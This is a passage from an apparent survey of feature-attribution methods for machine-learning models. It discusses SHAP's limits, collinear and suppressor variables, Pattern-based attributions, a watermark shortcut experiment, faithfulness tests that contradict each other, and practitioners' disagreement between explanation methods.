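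The results were close to those of random guessing, both for the rising-or-falling question on a wine-quality dataset and for the flat-or-varying question on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy could exceed 50% only because one answer was more common than the other. If the output rises with 70% of the features, a user who always answers "rising" is right 70% of the time without looking at any attribution.

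Nobody designed these networks to fool an explanation method, so the experiments are fairly strong evidence against reading SHAP scores as advice about small changes. The scores may still be correct. A score of 1 for g is the correct difference between g(1) and g(0), but it doesn't measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, which is what the user wanted to know.

Once the question is definite, running the model again can answer it. One more query, at x = 0.9, returns 0.9 for f, 1.2 for g and 1 for h, compared with 1 for each at the input itself. A longer search can settle whether the output stays flat over a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any departure of at least 0.1 from the current output within a distance of 0.5. Any such departure means the output differs from its current value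 over a stretch at least 0.1 long. The neighbourhood is 1 unit wide, so a random query within it has at least a 10% chance of landing in that stretch. After 44 such queries, the chance of having missed the departure is below 1%, and if the model is flat, the search never reports one.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, in which the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. Running many queries takes little compute for a small loan model but far more for a very large network. The user also has to decide how big a departure matters and how far to look, which is the kind of choice the axioms seemed to make unnecessary.

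### How simple a model has to be

If detours cause the trouble, limiting them should help. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out which limits are enough. They start with all the models in some class that give the applicant the same score, then keep only those that also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other applicants, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the original set.

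By this definition, SHAP with the marginal rule is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A tree's depth is the largest number of yes-or-no tests it applies before making a prediction. The applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in a separate tiny box that avoids all those points, and then change the predictions for those applicants without changing the scores. A tree of depth three cannot do this for many applicants, because it has at most eight boxes. SHAP is therefore informative once the depth has a limit. The negative result assumes continuous features, so that no two applicants share an exact value. In the bank's data, many applicants would have the same number of late payments, so the argument would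 not carry over directly.

Gradients, the slopes of the output at one point, are likewise uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the slope's size is limited. They become informative when there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

The result holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, which seem ideal for SHAP. In such a model, the SHAP score for debt ratio is that feature's contribution minus its average contribution. But if each function can be a tree of unlimited depth, the correct score for a debt ratio of 0.5 implies nothing about a debt ratio of 0.51. Collecting explanations for any finite number of applicants doesn't solve this.

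This standard is strict because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. Someone who has seen a thousand similar SHAP scores may reasonably expect the next one to be similar, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. The standard is also very lenient, since an explanation that excludes almost nothing can still count as informative. The negative results are therefore more impressive than the positive ones. Even for shallow trees, nobody has shown that a SHAP score contains enough information for an applicant to act on.

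Günther and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are useless. A programmer looking for a bug can check a misleading explanation and discard it, but a refused applicant usually can't. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the view that people shouldn't rely on these methods until their target is perfectly defined "explainability perfectionism". It treats the missing definitions mostly as a guide for research, which seems right for debugging. For the applicant, Günther and colleagues suggest supplying more information with the explanation, such as a limit on how complex the model is.

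### Two inputs that carry the same information

Limiting a model's complexity doesn't remove a different problem, which arises when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. In the bank's data, income and debt ratio might carry so much of the same information that a model could rely on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

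- **Faithful:** if a feature has a higher importance score than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

The proof takes four lines. If the bank trains its model twice with different random seeds, income may score higher in the first model and debt ratio in the second. A complete ranking must put one first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for the second model too, which is unfaithful to that model. The only assumption is that training can produce both kinds of model, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property.

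They checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, as part of a collection of 305 theorems. The collection relies on 16 axioms, but the core theorem uses none of them and assumes only the Rashomon property. Translating the work into Lean exposed two inconsistencies in their original axioms.

The theorem is less damaging to explanations of a single model than its name suggests. It concerns using one ranking to describe two models that differ, and a bank that uses only one of them can report that model's ranking correctly. The theorem also defines "faithful" relative to whatever importance scores the user has chosen, so it doesn't show whether those scores measure anything useful.

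These changes in ranking matter more when people treat a ranking as a fact about the world, or about any model trained on the same data. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than a tenth of the models. In a well-known breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks 48% of the time. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of refused applicants had a different top reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

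Correlated features don't always produce unstable rankings. The same tests on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club found three pairs of correlated features, but none had an unstable ranking. The applicant's age, for instance, contributed about three times as much as the length of their credit history, so their order never changed and the theorem's assumption didn't hold.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models and report a tie when the features are indistinguishable. For the breast-cancer pair, averages over 25 models still changed order 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had only 50 in total, so this is weak evidence that the order had settled. The average also describes the whole group of models rather than the one the bank used, which is the one a refused applicant wants to know about.

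### Building scores from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive and abandon most of them. They first show that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to unused inputs, its scores for a smooth model equal each feature's slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose size depends on how sharply the model curves. For a linear model, the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree, but linear models hardly need explaining. For other models, methods that satisfy these axioms can still disagree.

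Their alternative starts with a model so simple that its explanation seems obvious. The model takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If the first input lies within the rectangle's horizontal range, its score is the rectangle's height; otherwise its score is zero. They reason that the second input hardly matters when the rectangle is tall, so the first should get most of the credit. Likewise, the second input's score is the rectangle's width if it lies within the vertical range, and zero otherwise.

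Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there. Adding up the rectangles' scores, and letting the rectangles shrink, gives the first input the score

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

which is the average output when the first input keeps its value and the second takes every value equally often. For the model f(x, y) = xy at the point (1, 0.5), the scores are 0.5 and 0.25. They add up to 0.75, although the output is only 0.5 and the output at (0, 0) is zero, so this method isn't complete.

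Because this rule gives up the axioms, it can give nonzero scores to inputs the model doesn't use. If a model always returns 1, the rule gives each of its two inputs a score of 1. Subtracting the model's overall average would fix this, but that is a further choice that the rectangles don't determine.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that different scores for the rectangles lead to different methods. They also prove that, under a mild continuity condition, every linear method is a weighted sum, or integral, of the model's outputs. Choosing an attribution method therefore means choosing the weights. The conditional and marginal rules correspond to two such choices, so the dispute between them is about which weights to use.

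The framework can distinguish the three one-input models, but only if the user specifies what to measure. The rectangle rule gives f, g and h a score of 1 each, as the complete methods did. Weights of +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 0.9 instead give scores of 0.1, −0.2 and 0, which identify f as rising, g as falling and h as flat.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also try to choose the weights by optimisation. They use linear models, treat the features with large coefficients as the correct answer, and maximise recall, the share of those features that receive a high score. But a method that gives every feature a high score has perfect recall, and for most models nobody has a list of the correct features.

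## Suppressor variables: what it means for a model to use an input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau treat a linear model's large coefficients as the correct answer. Researchers dispute this choice, although it seems safe because a linear model's workings are fully visible. A linear model with only two inputs is enough to show why they dispute it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes data in which the first input is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target to predict and the second input, X₂, is noise unrelated to Y. The best model is f = x₁ + x₂, which adds the noise back and recovers Y exactly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2, and the model returns −2 + 3 = 1.

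With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values both give −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂, each input's weight times its value. X₂ gets the larger score although it carries no information about the target, and X₁, which is informative, appears to count against the right answer.

A suppressor variable, such as X₂, is uninformative about the target but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret a reading. Suppose the normal value is 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70. A reading of 140 is then 25 points too high for the younger patient but only 5 points too high for the older one. Age therefore affects the model's output even though the disease is equally common at every age. In photographs,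 lighting or weather can play the same role.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues use this example to argue for a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to inputs statistically associated with the target Y, meaning that each such input carries some information about Y on its own. A method that gives X₂ a clearly non-zero score violates it. The requirement is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't determine how large a score should be, and a method that gave every input a zero would satisfy it.

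Many popular methods don't. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores for a slightly more general problem, in which one input contains the class (−1 or 1) plus noise, and the other contains only noise that correlates with the first input's noise. These methods give the suppressor a non-zero score:

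- gradients, LIME and integrated gradients
- SHAP with either the marginal or the conditional rule
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through a network one layer at a time
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one input varies
- permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling one input's values
- counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would change the decision

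A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero in this problem, and all of them use the correlations in the training data. One is Pattern, which scores an input by how strongly it varies with the model's output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports experiments on simulated linear data in which various methods also failed to reject suppressors. It acknowledges that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

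An attribution rule can draw on the data and still give a suppressor the larger score, as the conditional Shapley rule shows. Suppose Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₂ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. With no input known, the expected output is 0. Learning that X₂ is 3 leaves it at 0, and learning that X₁ is −2 moves it to about −0.22. Learning both moves it to 1. So X₂ adds nothing if it comes first and 1.22 if it comes second, and averaging the two gives it a score of 0.61, against 0.39 for X₁. The suppressor, X₂, again scores higher because it is uninformative alone but very informative once X₁ is known.

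### Why deletion tests favour the suppressor

A common way to check an attribution is to delete the inputs with high scores and see whether the model gets worse. In the two-input example, setting X₂ to zero leaves f = x₁, so the output contains the noise again. With the distribution above, the sign of the output then matches Y only 63% of the time, instead of always. A method that gives X₂ a high score therefore does better on a deletion test than one that gives it zero.

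Wilming and colleagues proved that accuracy also falls in their more general problem, whether one deletes the suppressor or shuffles its values. They conclude that such tests can't show that an explanation is correct. But a high score for X₂ does predict the loss of accuracy. The score is wrong only if it should measure what X₂ reveals about the target on its own.

### Two quantities called importance

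On one view, the score of 3 is right because the model's output depends on X₂. Changing x₂ from 3 to 4 changes the output from 1 to 2, and Janzing and colleagues want a score to capture this kind of effect. Chen and colleagues defend both Shapley rules, but for most uses of explainable AI they too would rather have scores that describe the model than scores that describe the data. An engineer who saw a zero for X₂ might disconnect the sensor that supplies it and ruin the predictions.

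Haufe and colleagues reply that X₂ and X₁ don't vary separately in the world. If X₂ rises by 1, X₁ falls by 1, and the output stays the same. The output is statistically independent of X₂, so they question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They also expect people to misread the score. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with a disease may reject a good model after seeing that its diagnosis depends heavily on age. A scientist may waste an experiment on an input that was only cancelling noise.

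One side measures **dependence**, which is whether the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The other measures **association**, which is whether an input, taken alone, carries information about the target. A suppressor has dependence but no association. The reverse happens when an input duplicates an informative one and the model doesn't use the duplicate.

No single score can report both, and several practical questions need more than either:

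| Question | Dependence | Association | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer drop this input? | answers it | can mislead | – |
| Does a hiring model treat a protected attribute unfairly? | shows whether the model reads it | shows whether it predicts performance in the data | a comparison of outputs between groups |
| Does a diagnosis rely on a confounder in the scan? | shows whether the model reads it | shows whether it goes with the disease in the data | knowledge of how the data arose |
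| What should someone change to improve the real outcome? | no | no | knowledge of causes |

In the hiring case, suppose that an aptitude test underrates women by five points, and that women and men do the job equally well. A model that adds five points to women's test scores depends on sex, although sex isn't associated with job performance. A regulator could learn from a dependence score that the model uses sex, but not that it does so to correct the test. If the regulator then had sex removed from the inputs, the model would underrate women as the test does. From an association score of zero, the regulator couldn't tell that the model uses sex at all, which matters if a rule forbids that outright.

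Suppose a hospital's marker appears on some of the scans. If it appears more often on scans of sick patients, a model can use it as a shortcut that will fail at other hospitals. If it is equally common on scans of sick and healthy patients but covers some tissue, a model may use it only to subtract it from the image. The output depends on the marker in both cases, and only the marker's association with the disease distinguishes them. But that association alone doesn't show that the model took the shortcut, so the hospital also needs to check whether the output depends on the marker. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) write in *Feature salience* that combining a model of all the inputs with a statistical test of each input alone can separate suppressors from informative inputs, and used inputs from unused ones.

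Even with both results, we can't tell whether an associated input is a cause of the disease, a symptom of it, or a confounder (a by-product of something that also affects the target). This matters most for interventions, because treating a symptom may change a model's output without curing the patient, and changing a suppressor can't affect the target.

### Inputs that matter only together

The association property has a serious weakness of its own, because it applies to inputs one at a time. Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and Y is 1 if exactly one lands heads. Each coin alone carries no information about Y, so the property requires a score of zero for both, even though together they determine Y.

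Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that testing inputs one at a time is insufficient and propose a causal version of the Shapley value. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and carbohydrates are measured in grams. A reading of 149 is typical of a diabetic who ate 60 grams. But somebody without diabetes who ate 160 grams would typically have the same reading, so a large breakfast makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Ordinary Shapley values that condition on the observed glucose therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

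Martin and Haufe keep Shapley's weights but change how the other inputs enter the calculation. They imagine setting the glucose reading from outside rather than observing it, which cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then scores zero, and glucose gets the credit for breakfast's help in interpreting the reading. The two coins still get credit, because they cause Y. The method needs a causal diagram of the data, which researchers rarely have, and the number of combinations to model doubles with each additional input. Its scores describe how the inputs relate to Y rather than what a particular trained model does, so an engineer checking that model would still need a measure of dependence.

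### Pattern methods

The Pattern method needs no causal diagram. Haufe and other colleagues proposed it in 2014 for linear models, and it scores each input by its covariance with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the two-input example, the output equals Y. The covariance of X₁ with Y is the variance of Y, which is 1 if Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The covariance of X₂ with Y is 0. The scores are therefore 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

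This works because the model is perfect. Suppose that training shrinks the weights a little and produces f = x₁ + 0.9x₂. The output is now Y − 0.1X₂, and if X₂ has a standard deviation of 3, the covariance between X₂ and the output is −0.9. Pattern then gives X₂ a non-zero score, even though X₂ has no association with Y. The score is still informative, because it shows that the model hasn't removed all the noise. But it measures an input's association with the output, which matches its association with the target only if the model's errors are unrelated to that input. Pattern can also give a non-zero score to an input that the model never reads, as the conditional Shapley rule does.

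*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. People often consider such models self-explanatory, but a sloping curve may only be cancelling noise. The paper's method, PatternGAM, refits each curve to the target without the other features, so the curve flattens if its feature predicts nothing on its own. Applied to a model of hospital deaths, PatternGAM distinguished several roles that features played (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2026, slides). One feature carried no information about mortality but affected the predictions. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted mortality on its own, but the model did not use it.

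For models in general, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal, which works in three steps:

1. Fit a simple linear model near the input, as LIME does.
2. Collect real training examples and weight them by their closeness to the input.
3. Score each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output across those examples, divided by the variance of that output plus a small stabilising term.

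They use the linear model's output instead of the true labels because scores based on the labels would explain the task rather than the model.

The suppressor also provably gets a score of exactly zero in a small non-linear example. But the proof uses correlations across the whole dataset, which weaken inside a small neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach the same proportions as the linear model's weights, and the suppressor's score is no longer zero. The user therefore has to choose a neighbourhood width, as with LIME, and the neighbourhood must also contain enough training examples. The inputs must be aligned too, so that a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. This is realistic for standardised medical scans but not for holiday photographs.

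To test such methods, researchers create data in which they know which inputs are informative. XAI-TRIS is a collection of small artificial images in which a T-shaped or L-shaped figure is mixed with noise. In the simplest version, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other, so the informative pixels are those of the two figures. Smoothing the noise correlates each pixel with its neighbours. *EXACT* (2024), which presents a platform for such benchmarks, explains that background pixels near a figure then become suppressors. A model can use them to estimate the noise on the figure and subtract it.

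On the harder XAI-TRIS tasks, where the class depends on a combination of figures or the figures move and rotate, PatternLocal's attributions were generally much closer to the ground truth than those of the other methods. But Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against that ground truth, which users with real data don't have. The benchmark also treats association with the class as the right target, so if a network uses background pixels, a method that highlights them scores worse even though it correctly shows what the network depends on.

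PatternLocal did no better than two edge-detection filters, and sometimes did worse, on images with moving figures and smoothed noise. An edge filter highlights sharp changes in brightness without using any model, so attribution methods might also score well by highlighting whatever stands out in an image.

### A watermark that may or may not matter

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this possibility, starting from a well-known 2019 result. Lapuschkin and colleagues had applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the heatmap seemed to have exposed a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues asked whether a heatmap would highlight a watermark even without such a shortcut.

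They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each version. They then applied five attribution methods, at their default settings, to all the networks on the same test photographs with and without a watermark.

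Networks trained on confounded images ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time when the test images were also confounded. On balanced test images this fell to 79%, so these networks had relied on the watermark. Networks trained on balanced images scored about 89% on both kinds of test images.

The attributions hardly reflected this difference. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while training on confounded rather than balanced images explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained on images without watermarks.

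The scores may still be right that a network's output depends on the watermark. A network trained on balanced images may detect the watermark in order to subtract it, and an unfamiliar watermark can disturb a network that was trained without any. The performance of the networks trained without watermarks fell slightly, from 90% to 87%, when half the test images had them. But the heatmaps are little help in finding shortcuts, because they look much the same whether or not the network relies on one.

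In a stronger test, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that large numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well. But with the gradient-based version of SHAP and one of two variants of LRP, adding the bright watermark lowered the importance of the area it covered instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three training datasets. This may be because it multiplies each slope by the input's distance from the baseline, so with the common baseline of zero, pixels with larger numbers tend to get larger scores. The other two methods still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond more to edges.

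A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, varied the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class during training.

The study used one type of network and didn't measure how much importance the cats and dogs received, so other networks or carefully tuned settings might do better. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been a shortcut, but the difference was too small to identify a shortcut from a heatmap. The fall from 92% to 79% on balanced images revealed the shortcut without any attribution method.

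## Faithfulness: tests that disagree with each other and with people's understanding

Clark and colleagues could judge their heatmaps because they had planted the watermark themselves and could check which networks relied on it. Most researchers can't check explanations this way, so they test for faithfulness to the model instead. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) writes out eight published ways of scoring faithfulness and proves that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

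### Deleting and inserting features

On a photograph, the deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, such as zero.
3. Run the model again and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
4. Continue down the ranking until no pixels are left, then measure the area under the curve of recorded scores.

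A small area is better, because it means the score dropped sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order. In this test a large area is better, because it means the score recovered early.

For text, researchers often test a single set of words that the explanation marks as important. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when they delete those words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those words, so lower is better.

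Deletion and insertion can give opposite results for the same explanation, even though they seem to check the same thing. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, both set to 1, and returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose also that an explanation ranks A as the more important input. Deleting A leaves the output at 1 because B is still 1, so the explanation gets the worst possible deletion result. Adding A to an empty input, where both are 0, raises the output from 0 to 1, so the explanation gets the best possible insertion result. If the model instead needs both inputs to be 1, the results swap, because deleting A lowers the output to 0 and adding only A to the empty input leaves it at 0.

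Both tests give correct results about the OR model. In that model, A is enough to produce the output but isn't needed for it, and "A is important" could mean either that A is enough or that A is needed.

Shanklin and colleagues give a slightly larger example in which three tests each rank a different explanation first. The third test, infidelity, uses the attribution scores to predict how much altering the input will change the output, and measures the average squared error of those predictions. The model has four inputs and returns 20 when all of them are present. Deleting a single input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. The two tests based on sets of features use each explanation's two highest-scoring inputs.

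| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Output lost on keeping only the top two (low is good) | Output lost on deleting the top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The top row perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one input. But inputs 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so inputs 3 and 4 are the most damaging pair to delete. The model isn't especially strange, since adding an input never lowers its output.

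The results also depend on settings such as the value that replaces a deleted pixel. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that researchers can adjust such settings, deliberately or not, until a favoured method wins. A bad explanation can score well even without such adjustments. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Poppi and colleagues made a deliberately wrong heatmap, Fake-CAM, that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

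### Training again without the features

Deleting part of a photograph produces an image unlike anything the model saw in training, so a drop in the model's score may come from the strangeness of the image rather than the lost information. Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to try to avoid this problem. Researchers delete the top-ranked features from all the examples, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. They then repeat the process with randomly chosen features for comparison. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random, and that their ranking varied with the dataset.

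Retraining avoids the strange pictures, but it tests a new network instead of the original. Suppose the bank's data contain two identical income columns and its network uses only one. Deleting that column changes the network's scores. A network trained without it would use the other column and be just as accurate, so remove-and-retrain would treat the deleted column as unimportant.

The opposite can happen in the OR example. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a model trained without A is right whenever B is 1 and half the time when B is 0. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so A counts as important, even though deleting A made no difference when both inputs were 1. Remove-and-retrain measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which may be little help in understanding the model that refused somebody a loan. It also requires enough access to retrain the model,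 which people who need an explanation often don't have.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by randomizing the model's weights while keeping the input the same. They computed a heatmap for a trained image classifier, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. They then randomized the remaining layers, one layer or block at a time, back toward the input. If the heatmap still looks the same once all the learned weights are gone, it can't depend on what the network learned, so an engineer can't use it to find out what the network learned wrongly.

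In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

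Integrated gradients could pass or fail depending on how one compared the heatmaps. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the heatmaps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised many layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

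Four years later, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this test and a deletion test favoured different methods. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did badly on the weight-randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the deletion test, which covered parts of the image with blurred patches.

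Binder and colleagues give two reasons why a bigger change in the heatmap on the randomisation test doesn't mean a better explanation. First, a heatmap of pure noise does extremely well on the test, because each new draw of noise is unrelated to the last. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps their scores. Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. The test is still useful as a warning about methods whose heatmaps never change.

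Researchers still disagree about how to measure the change in a heatmap after randomising a model's layers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two pictures look, and cites Binder and colleagues' criticism of it. But in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), structural similarity was the only one of three measures that showed much change in one method's heatmaps after the researchers randomised the last layers of a classifier. The rank correlation with the original heatmaps was about 1.00 and the similarity in the direction of their edges about 0.99, but structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56.

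### Overlap with a known region

Experimenters who build their own data can compare the heatmap with the part of the input that determines the answer. Suppose that part is 30 steps long in a series of 200, and the heatmap highlights a stretch of the same length, 9 steps too far right. The two stretches share 21 steps, which is 70% of the highlighted area. Another common score, intersection over union, divides the shared steps by all the steps in either stretch, which gives 21/39, or 54%, for the same heatmap.

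An overlap score also assumes that the model relies on the region the experimenter had in mind. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. A heatmap that covered the dog exactly would get a perfect score even for one of Clark and colleagues' networks that had relied partly on the watermark.

Comparisons with experts have the same weakness. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair, Not the Model* reports that all seven heatmap methods in a 2022 benchmark of chest X-rays did significantly worse than radiologists. Some of that gap may come from the networks rather than the heatmaps, if the networks use parts of the image that radiologists ignore.

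### Choosing a test for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues don't expect anyone to find the one correct test. They argue that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and that a list of important features can stand for several claims. It might mean that the model needs these features, or that they are enough. People have to decide which claim to check, and how they plan to use the explanation can help them decide.

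Their test case is American lending law, which requires a lender that refuses credit to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking those reasons with single-baseline Shapley values, using an approved profile as the baseline. The law gives some guidance on which profile to use. A notice should show applicants where they fell short, and one example in the official interpretation compares them with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be close to the pass mark. The Wells Fargo researchers used a more favourable profile in their illustration, although their procedure allows other choices.

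The law gives less guidance on features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit applications independently add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature in the combination, so a notice limited to two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the risk score by the full 4. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

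Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but fail in the OR case. If a short history and heavy use of credit were each enough to add the 4, correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Their approach narrowed the choice of baseline, but lending has unusually detailed rules about explanations, and most uses of heatmaps have no such guidance.

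### When two methods conflict

Practitioners often find that two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Almost all routinely used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often met conflicting explanations. They objected when the methods picked out different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. Differences in the numbers alone didn't bother them, because they knew that LIME and SHAP compute different quantities.

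Krishna and colleagues then measured these kinds of conflict between six methods, using eight models and four datasets of defendants' records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, so they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top words.

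On the photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on the choice of features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

Some of these conflicts can arise even when no method is wrong. On the defendants' records, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed, as would be expected, because slope and slope times value are different measures of importance. The transparent loan formula showed the same difference.

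In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants strongly favoured KernelSHAP and rarely chose gradient × input. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method was inherently better, for example because it had a better theory or was more recent. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because the correct explanation of a model that has learned a shortcut will be counterintuitive.

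Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a further metric such as fidelity. The choice of metric can determine the winner, so using one is less principled than it sounds. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

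### Agreement since 2022

Newer work still finds conflicts. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME and two versions of SHAP, and finds that they sometimes disagree on the size of a feature's importance, or even on its direction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies another source of conflict, in which different types of model make the same predictions but have different attributions.

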